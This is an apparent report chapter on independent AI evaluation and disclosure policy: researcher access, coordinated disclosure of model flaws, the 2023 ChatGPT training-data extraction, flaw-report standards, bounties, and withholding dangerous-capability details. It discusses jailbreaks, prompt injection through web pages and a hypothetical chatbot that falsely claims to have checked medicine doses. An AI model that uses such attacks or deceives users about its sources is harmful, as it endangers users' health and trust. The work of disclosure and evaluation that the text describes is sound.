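Longpre and colleagues also criticize how companies choose participants. Applicants often hear nothing back, and many researchers believe knowing someone at OpenAI helps. This belief could be wrong, since the programs may be short of staff, but the companies could do more to dispel it by publishing their criteria and how many applications they reject.

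### Should developers choose who tests them?

Developers have good reasons to vet people before giving them special access. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the prompts for a study of weapons advice may look like those of someone who wants a weapon. Charnock and colleagues, who favor wider access for evaluators, accept that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help carry out a cyberattack. A company that removes its safeguards for the wrong person will deserve some of the blame for any harm that follows.

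Publishing conversation logs also raises serious privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A careless release could be even worse than the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to a political consulting firm.

But a company can use the same reasons to cut off a critic's access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, and said that its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. The commission's head of consumer protection replied that the agreement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research. Even an honest company will be tempted to prefer researchers who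 share its assumptions or have been polite about its previous models. The public would then see a lot of competent research, but mostly on questions that the company doesn't mind people asking.

The risks also depend on the kind of access. Someone who tests a public chatbot with its safeguards on can do little that any other customer can't, so there is little reason to vet them. Raw conversation logs and models without safeguards carry more risk, so somebody should check who gets them, though it need not be the developer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers may see non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and agree to publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask for changes if a request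 would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it doesn't choose the researchers. The EU didn't write this rule for AI models, but a similar one for AI developers could address most of their worries about misuse and privacy without letting them choose who studies their models.

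## Coordinated disclosure, from software flaws to model flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model has to decide whom to tell first. Security researchers have long faced the same decision about ordinary software, and many settled on coordinated disclosure, which means first telling the party that can fix the flaw, then telling the public once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Reformers now want to treat model flaws the same way, which works well for some flaws and badly for others.

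### How it works for software

The usual steps are these:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software, enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real. If nobody replies, the finder may ask a neutral coordinator to help.
3. The vendor writes and tests a fix, called a patch.
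4. The vendor releases the patch and the finder publishes the details, sometimes after giving users a few weeks to install it.
5. If there is no patch by the deadline, the finder publishes the details anyway.

In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and vendors, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It still uses this deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an earlier or later date in special cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or when a fix would require changing a technical standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

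Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors decide when flaws were made public. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding some of the same flaws on their own.

A vendor that controls the disclosure date loses little by waiting. It can promise a fix next quarter, and a finder who loses patience and publishes will look reckless. If the finder sets a deadline in the first email, the flaw becomes public by default when the deadline passes, and the finder doesn't have to prove that the vendor is stalling. The vendor can ask for more time, but Project Zero extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The vendor also can't avoid the deadline by denying the problem, because if it refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats the report as describing an ordinary bug and publishes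 it.

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them, about 4.5%, without a patch. It reports that one vendor began responding 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures. It acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others found.

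People have criticized disclosure deadlines as too long and as too short. When CERT/CC announced its policy, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys". Others worry about publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed. Project Zero answers that each of its reports usually describes only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in.

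In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing that a flaw exists before describing it. Within about a week of a report, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that this is meant to help companies further down the supply chain. If a chipmaker fixes a driver, for example, phone makers still have to put the fix into their own updates, and with early notice they know to ask for it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, was still current in November 2026. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure on vendors in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), but worried that notices that don't mention severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

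### The ChatGPT training data case

Coordinated disclosure can work for a model, as it did in 2023 after researchers found that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, including real people's contact details. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* gives the dates of the disclosure.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 | Milad Nasr, while working on a different paper, notices ChatGPT behaving strangely |
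| July 31 | The team confirms that long passages of its output match a public dataset |
| August 30 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| November 28 | The team publishes the paper, 90 days after telling OpenAI |

The team had recovered several megabytes of training data for about $200. It also sent early drafts to the creators of the public models in the study, including Meta's LLaMA and Mistral. OpenAI blocked the attack before publication, and ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried it.

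The deadline applied only to OpenAI. The researchers spent 30 days writing up the confirmed finding before they told the company, so ChatGPT's users waited 120 days for a public warning. Thirty days is not very long for writing a scientific paper, but a finder who demands quick action from a vendor should probably send a short report first and finish the paper later.

OpenAI's fix was also incomplete, as the researchers had predicted. They distinguish a vulnerability, which is an underlying weakness, from an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of it. Filtering out their particular request stopped the exploit but didn't fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized a lot of its training data and could be pushed into repeating it. Publication was useful partly because other researchers then knew to look for different exploits of the same weakness.

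### Where models differ from software

Many model flaws have no clean patch. A programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting a few lines of code, but nobody can find the few numbers in a model that make it memorize phone numbers. The developer can filter requests, train the model further or replace it, but each may fix the flaw only partly. Coordinated disclosure can still work for these flaws if the publication date doesn't depend on a fix.

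Project Zero has recently made the same change for software. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on November 13 that the team would publish a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. One reason is that the team and the vendor often needed several messages to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Someone who reports a flaw in a model could likewise set a date and then publish what the developer changed and which variations of the attack still work. But a fixed date would be a mistake for a few very dangerous abilities that no developer can remove.

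Model flaws may also appear only some of the time. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting tool for AI flaws, notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes a report harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot reveals private data in 3% of attempts. A developer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing the problem (0.97²⁰), and might reject the report in good faith. The developer could also wrongly conclude that a fix worked. Even if nothing had changed, 100 attempts in a row would reveal no private data about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

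Some software bugs are intermittent too, so this is a difference of degree. The disclosure steps can stay the same, but the report needs to state how many times the finder tried and how often the flaw appeared. After the fix, the developer needs to run enough tests to detect a flaw that rare.

A flaw in one company's model often exists in others, because developers use similar data and methods. Software security has precedents for handling shared flaws. Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers, were made public after 216 days instead of 90. *FLARE-AI* describes a formal protocol, Vultron, for coordinating many vendors. But Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the party responsible for the fix, because it has found that sharing reports more widely leads to leaks and slower patches. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a flaw before the deadline,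 telling ten developers carries a risk of about 18%. Telling only one of them could be worse, since the other nine developers' users would be unprotected on the day of publication. Coordinated disclosure therefore needs a trusted coordinator and one shared publication date, and the deadline should be shorter when many companies know about the flaw.

The comparison with software flaws is weakest for flaws in a model's behavior. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot falsely claims to have checked medicine doses against an official source in 8% of relevant conversations, and tells the developer on March 1. If both follow the 90-day custom, the public learns of the flaw on May 30, and until then people will keep trusting doses the chatbot never checked.

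A long embargo is the wrong practice when a chatbot lies about its sources. Secrecy protected ChatGPT's data in 2023 because an attacker who learned of the flaw could have used it. Hardly anyone can exploit the knowledge that a chatbot lies about its sources, but patients can protect themselves as soon as they know. The developer also has nothing to patch. Retraining may reduce how often the chatbot lies, but it could take months and might teach the model to lie less detectably.

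The researcher should still give the developer a short time to respond, perhaps a week or two, because the developer might find a mistake in the test or add a warning to the app before the news comes out. Security rules would make sense again if an outsider could trigger the deception on purpose, for instance by hiding text in a web page to make the chatbot recommend a fake pharmacy.

### The 2025 proposal

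The most detailed attempt to adapt these practices is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper whose 34 authors also repeated the call for safe harbors. Their affiliations include Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarize the paper's proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The paper presents a standard AI flaw report, because researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom. The table shows the report's main fields, filled in for the invented case of the medicine doses.

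| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name, the model version and the app |
| Timestamps | February 10 to 24 |
| Description and steps to reproduce | The chatbot claims to have checked an official source without opening it; 50 prompts attached |
| Policy violated | The developer's published promise that the model won't mislead users |
| Tags for setting priorities | Health; deception; affects ordinary users |
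| Frequency | 40 of 500 conversations, or 8% |

The policy field helps a reporter show that a model's behavior is a flaw. A security team can usually agree that a stolen password is a problem, but a developer may reply that an odd answer is just how models behave. That reply is harder to make when the report cites the developer's own rule. The frequency field, which the paper recommends for flaws in a model's outputs, addresses flaws that appear only some of the time.

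The authors also want every developer to run a disclosure program that accepts reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, lets finders report anonymously, and protects those who follow the rules from legal action. Many companies offer only an email address. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that people now either email flaws discreetly to a developer, who may never mention them again, or publicize them on social media, and that neither approach ensures a fix.

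The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that several developers share. Whoever finds such a flaw would send the center one report, and the center would pass it on to the companies that train the models, the sites that host them, the businesses that build apps on them and, where relevant, government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

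The center would solve a real problem, since a lone graduate student can't easily find out which products contain a given model. But its collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable, so it would need very good security. It could also easily become too accommodating to developers if it relied on them for money or cooperation. CERT/CC's rule of publishing after 45 days by default would help, because a developer that wanted more time would have to persuade the center to change the date.

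In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support a "default to disclosure" for flaws that independent evaluators find. Both work at HackerOne, which would benefit commercially if more developers opened programs for reporting flaws, but which also has relevant experience with software flaws.

### What has been built, and what bounties keep secret

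FLARE-AI is a working website built around the standard report. Anyone can fill in one form and send it to several recipients, which may include developers, government agencies, incident databases and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares it to the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that 49 experts from 32 organizations helped to develop it, but that for now it delivers reports to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. FLARE-AI therefore provides the form but at most part of a coordination center, since somebody still has to get the developers who receive a report to agree on a disclosure date.

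Developers have also broadened their own programs, though unevenly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays people who report serious risks of abuse even if they aren't security flaws. It covers, for example, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023. A version of the security policy that Anthropic posted on HackerOne excludes problems with what its models write, and asks people to email safety issues and jailbreaks to a separate address. That is better than refusing such reports, but it is close to the arrangement Longpre and Appel criticize.

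Some bounties have secrecy terms that remove the pressure a disclosure deadline creates. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which began in April, has the same kind of confidentiality agreement as the 2025 bounties. A participant who signs it can't threaten to publish if OpenAI is slow, so OpenAI controls the timing of disclosure, as software vendors did before deadlines.

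OpenAI has many reasons of its own to fix this kind of flaw, but it could safely let participants disclose the date the safeguards failed and whether it has since blocked the attack. Project Zero publishes similar notices about Apple's software every week without helping attackers much.

People who find software flaws have learned to be careful about such terms. CERT/CC advises them to consider the legal implications of a confidentiality agreement before reporting a flaw. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it won't take part in any program that prohibits public disclosure. Most independent AI researchers have less money than VulnCheck and may not feel able to turn down $50,000.

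Companies sometimes relax these terms. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, lets partner organizations use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Tech Brew's *The Mythos Black Box Opens* reports that the partners originally asked for confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic later adapted them so partners could share key findings more widely.

### When finding outruns fixing

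A deadline assumes that the vendor could meet it by trying harder. AI has made this much less certain for software, because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public count for the open-source part of its work, and by November 2, 2026, the figures were as follows:

- Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws.
- Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real.
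- Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects. About 63% of these reports had not gone through the firms' checks, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.
- Maintainers had patched 629.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes any reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so these percentages should rise, but neither is close to Project Zero's record of more than 95%.

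The quality of the reports is part of the problem. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service, says it checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to check than 5,000.

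Maintainers and finders have mostly responded by shortening the period of secrecy.

| Organization | Earlier practice | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, with up to 30 more after a patch | 90 days in all; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| GNOME, a desktop system for Linux | 90 days | 30 days for flaws reported since August 1, 2026 |
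| curl | Private reports | Since October 26, 2026, public reports for low- and medium-severity flaws |

The main reason to give overworked maintainers less time before disclosure is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, since the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 in under two months. Publishing can also bring help, because outside volunteers sometimes try to fix a flaw once it is public (GNOME, 2026). A maintainer on an Openwall mailing list (2026) made a similar argument for publishing some AI-found flaws as soon as they are reported, though colleagues had also written in favor of the existing practice. According to GNOME,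 the Linux kernel's developers already publish reports immediately if they seem AI-generated, which GNOME considers extreme and unkind to maintainers.

With a shorter deadline, more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them. If a project receives 100 reports at once and can fix one flaw a day, 10 flaws are still unfixed when the details are published after 90 days, compared with 70 after 30 days. Vendors told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying to meet the deadline if it were shortened too abruptly, which is why Silvanovich's schedule takes more than a year. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* tries to prevent such backlogs by having the finder agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. That seems the better remedy, because the finder controls how many reports arrive.

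Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing full technical details of the flaw. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting another 30 days only gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days, down from 45, so that users have time to install the update. The wait may protect people from less capable attackers, but it also delays the information for defenders.

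Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In June, VulnCheck wondered whether the company would publish the 168 findings that were about to reach the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate to volunteers who had more reports than they could handle. But a deadline changes a vendor's behavior only if the vendor expects the finder to keep to it, and maintainers who get reports from Anthropic now have some reason to expect an extension.

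AI developers could soon receive a similar flood of reports, since a model that can find thousands of software flaws can also test other models for bad behavior. They can cope much better than curl's maintainers, because they have large staffs and can use their own models to sort the reports. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other people's software, and generally not to flaws outsiders report to Anthropic. If 30 days is enough for a volunteer project to deal with a critical flaw, a company worth more than a trillion dollars should usually be able to respond to one in its own model in the same time, even if the full remedy must wait for the next round of training.

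## Reporting a dangerous capability without spreading it

A disclosure deadline makes sense when publication becomes safe after a few weeks or months, but much less sense for a model that can help someone produce a biological weapon, because the instructions could stay dangerous for decades. The public still needs to know that such a model exists, so somebody has to decide how much of the finding to publish and who may see the rest.

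### Hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, because a skilled person who learns that something is possible can sometimes work out how to do it. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be dangerous. A report that ranked 20 pathogens by how much a model helped with each would contain no instructions, but it could save an attacker a long search.

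This definition is very broad. Bostrom counts threats to intellectual property and embarrassment as hazards, so a company could correctly call an unflattering test result an information hazard. People who discuss AI safety usually use the term to mean a danger to the public. This narrower meaning is more useful for deciding what to publish, because a company may stay silent to protect its intellectual property, to avoid embarrassment or to protect the public, and these reasons justify very different amounts of secrecy.

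| Reason for silence | Whom publication would hurt | Would the developer also object to publishing the same fact about a rival's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | The victims of an attack | Yes |
| Trade secret | The developer, because rivals could copy its work | No |
| Embarrassment | The developer, because people would think less of it | No |

The last column is a rough test of whether a developer's stated reason for withholding a result is sincere. If a developer says that publishing its model's score on a virology test would endanger the public, but would be happy to see a rival's score on the same test published, danger is probably not the real reason.

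Embarrassment can do harm, though. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee meetings stifled dissent. This is a good reason to keep internal arguments private, but not to hide the results.

### Four layers of a finding

A finding about a dangerous capability has four parts: that the capability exists, how dangerous it is, how the evaluators demonstrated it, and the materials that would let someone reproduce it.

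Suppose evaluators test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. They ask 60 people with no laboratory training to each write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. Experts grade the plans out of 100 without knowing who wrote them, and the average is 58 for the model group and 31 for the search group. The evaluators also find a jailbreak that gets similar help from the version the company intends to release.

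| Layer | The public | Vetted experts | Developer and government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | The model gives beginners useful help with a dangerous virus | | |
| How severe it is | The two averages, their uncertainty, and whether the safeguards hold | Which virus, and which steps the model helped with most | |
| How the evaluators showed it | The number of participants, the search engine comparison and the blind grading | The full questions, the grading rules and the prompting methods | |
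| Materials that reproduce it | | | The plans, the model's answers and the jailbreak |

The public can nearly always have the first layer, but the timing matters. Nobody outside the company can misuse a model that it hasn't released. If the model is already on sale and the jailbreak still works, an announcement would tell attackers which product to try, so the evaluators should warn the developer and the government first, and tell the public once the developer has blocked the jailbreak or withdrawn the model. A company that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them, but officials could use a short delay to warn others who can help, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA.

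The first layer can mislead people without the second. "Useful help" could describe a gap of 58 to 31 or of 33 to 31, and the smaller gap might be due to chance. Readers also need to know how well virologists would do. If virologists average 90, the model has helped beginners but left them far below expert level.

Vetted experts may need to read a few of the model's answers to judge whether the graders were right, but they can do this without taking copies home. Charnock and colleagues describe controls that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files each person opened. The developer should apply similar limits to its own staff, since most of them have no reason to see the jailbreak either.

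Anthropic roughly followed this division in its August 2026 report on the missing biological filters, which it published after closing the gap. OpenAI's biology bounties are much stricter because their confidentiality agreement covers even the first layer.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virologists have already tried to publish a finding without its details. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for humans. About 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed between people. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes official statements covering the first months of the dispute over publication.

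| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2011 | The US government announces that its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, wants the conclusions published without the methods and other details |
| January 20, 2012 | The researchers pause this kind of work for 60 days |
| February 16–17 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting concludes that redaction is not viable |
| March 29–30 | The NSABB changes its advice and supports publishing both papers after revision |
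| April 27 | News reports say the Dutch government has given Fouchier an export license for his paper |
| May 2 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June 21 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |
| January 2013 | The researchers end their pause, about a year after it began |

In its first recommendation, the board unanimously proposed that the public be told the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, and that the government build a secure system to give the details to scientists who needed them. This division is close to the one in the table of layers.

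That system did not exist yet. The WHO brought together 22 people, who read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with health laboratories around the world. Some also pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out the missing details, because the teams had used well-known methods. The details could also help laboratories that monitor bird flu look for the same mutations in nature.

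The NSABB then read revised papers, met the researchers and received a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved less virulent strains, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought they did. According to the Associated Press (2012), none of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died.

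Export law could have stopped publication even after the board changed its mind. Fouchier needed a license from the Dutch government to submit his paper to *Science*, CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Before he got it, he could not discuss his team's mutations at a Royal Society meeting, according to Science News' *Designer Flu*.

Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute, said that the benefit of sharing Fouchier's data "far outweighs the risk". His institute belonged to the agency that had funded the work, so he was not a neutral judge. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers in an attack. But such attacks are very rare, so this doesn't tell us much about whether publication was wise.

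The dispute shows that a government needs to set up controlled access before a dangerous paper arrives. Redaction failed partly because nobody could build a secure access system in a few weeks. Both sides of the NSABB agreed that such a system was urgently needed for future cases.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so at first it published only the smallest version. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

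Critics thought the delay was pointless. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build defenses. The team first gave the larger version's weights only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later.

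OpenAI did not know in advance how people would use GPT-2, so it released the model in stages and watched how people used each version before releasing a larger one. That caution can look excessive now, because GPT-2 is extremely weak by today's standards and its full release did no obvious harm. It also meant that for nine months most outside researchers could not study the largest version. Staged release has another limitation that would matter more for a dangerous model. Misuse of a small version, or the lack of it, is weak evidence about a larger one that can do much more, and a company can't recall weights it has published.

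### When publication helps defenders

Many people arguing about GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw often makes everyone safer. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers should not assume the same of their own work. Publication gives knowledge to both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which side can do more with it.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. It therefore most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". AI has probably moved the zone since 2020, because a beginner can now ask a chatbot to explain a technical paper.

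Publication helps defenders more under four conditions:

1. They did not already know about the danger.
2. The news leads more people to work on a solution.
3. An effective solution is possible.
4. The solution is cheap and quick to spread.

A software flaw often meets all four conditions, because a programmer can write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of computers automatically. Physical locks are a harder case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Nuclear weapons are harder still, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

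Many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only the effects on security, so the other benefits of publishing could still outweigh the harm.

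The same reasoning applies differently to different parts of a finding. An attacker learns little from a public warning that a model helps beginners with a virus, but the warning can lead legislators, customers and health officials to act. Publishing the jailbreak helps attackers more than defenders, because only the developer can block it in the model, and the developer can be told privately. A vaccine might take years, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers may be able to block a jailbreak for every customer within days. This is a strong argument for telling the developer quickly, but not for publishing the jailbreak.

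### The STREAM standard

Developers already publish some results about biological weapons in their system cards, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes in detail how to report them. Advice on the proposal came from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The first version covers chemistry and biology tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, but not studies of how much a model helps human participants, like the one in the virus example. It has 28 items in six groups, though some apply only to certain tests.

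| Group | Items | Examples of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | What danger the test concerns, what score would be alarming, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how often graders agreed |
| Getting the model's best performance | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards in place, the prompting methods |
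| Results | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it says that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. The developer can also black out parts of the sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how long each hidden passage is, and that the question is about average in difficulty.

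STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full and get a high score, but outsiders could then see that the test was bad.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 items in the overall comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers got the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what would have disproved its conclusions.

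Each report had a gap that made its results harder to interpret:

- OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments. It had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 had improved after all.
- Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and found that Gemini had beaten them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. On one test the humans had faced a harder version, which flatters the model.
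- Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just remembering facts.

All three reports came out before the standard did, so it would be unfair to treat these gaps as violations. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. A full account of prompting methods might help an attacker, but a human expert's average score probably wouldn't, so concern about weapons can't explain every omission. Many are more likely due to haste or a lack of agreed standards, and a checklist can help with both.

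### The case for restricting detail

The argument for publishing a finding without its most dangerous details runs roughly as follows:

1. Some details would help someone cause mass harm.
2. Once a detail is public, nobody can take it back or control who reads it.
3. The public can make its own decisions without these details.
4. The people who do need them can get them privately.
5. So developers and evaluators should publish the finding and restrict the details.

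The first premise is clearly true of a working jailbreak together with the answers it produces, but much less plausible for a test score. The bird flu case shows that experts can disagree about cases in between, so a developer shouldn't assume its own judgment is obviously right.

The second premise is hard to dispute. How much it matters depends on how many readers could use the detail, but if the weapon could kill thousands of people, one capable reader may be enough to make it important.

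The third is mostly right. A legislator deciding whether to require safeguards doesn't need to know which laboratory step a model explained best. But to decide whether to believe the finding, people need to see some of the method or hear from a trustworthy person who has seen it.

The fourth premise was false for bird flu in 2012, which is largely why the first plan failed. It is closer to true for AI, since some outside evaluators already see confidential material, but a developer can often still decide that nobody outside needs the details. The conclusion therefore holds only where outsiders actually have private access to them.

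### Objections and their remedies

Critics reply that danger can be a pretext for secrecy. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company that wants to hide a failed safeguard can say that describing the failure would help terrorists, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise.

An independent panel could review passages that developers cut on grounds of public safety. The developer would have no say in choosing the panel, which would include experts in biological security and AI evaluation. The panel would have two weeks to decide whether the danger was real. If it decided the danger was not real, the developer would have to restore the passage or claim a different ground, such as a trade secret. The panel would also publish how many cuts it had upheld. This review would go further than a materiality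 statement, which can't reverse a cut.

An arbiter could also protect the public from evaluators who publish too much. Suppose five teams independently find the same dangerous jailbreak, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. There is then about a 41% chance that at least one team publishes it. If all five had to ask the same competent panel first, the chance of a mistake would probably be much lower.

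The panel would cost money and delay some reports by two weeks. Its files would be a tempting target for thieves, and it would wrongly withhold some findings and wrongly release others. The NSABB unanimously recommended redaction, then changed its mind three months later, partly because it had new information. The panel should therefore be able to reopen a case and release what it withheld, though it couldn't take back what had already been published.

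A second objection is that outsiders cannot check a claim published without evidence. If the evaluators in the virus example published only that their model was dangerous, readers would have to take their word for it. The claim could understate the danger or overstate it. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its product seem powerful, or to persuade governments to restrict rivals that publish their weights.

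A second team could repeat the study with the confidential materials and publish its own averages. If it found a gap of 25 points where the first team had found 27, readers would have good reason to believe both. The teams could also run a public version of the test using a harmless microbe that requires similar laboratory skills, so that anyone could check at least part of the result. On the first day, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code computed from the file that would let readers confirm years later that nobody had changed it.

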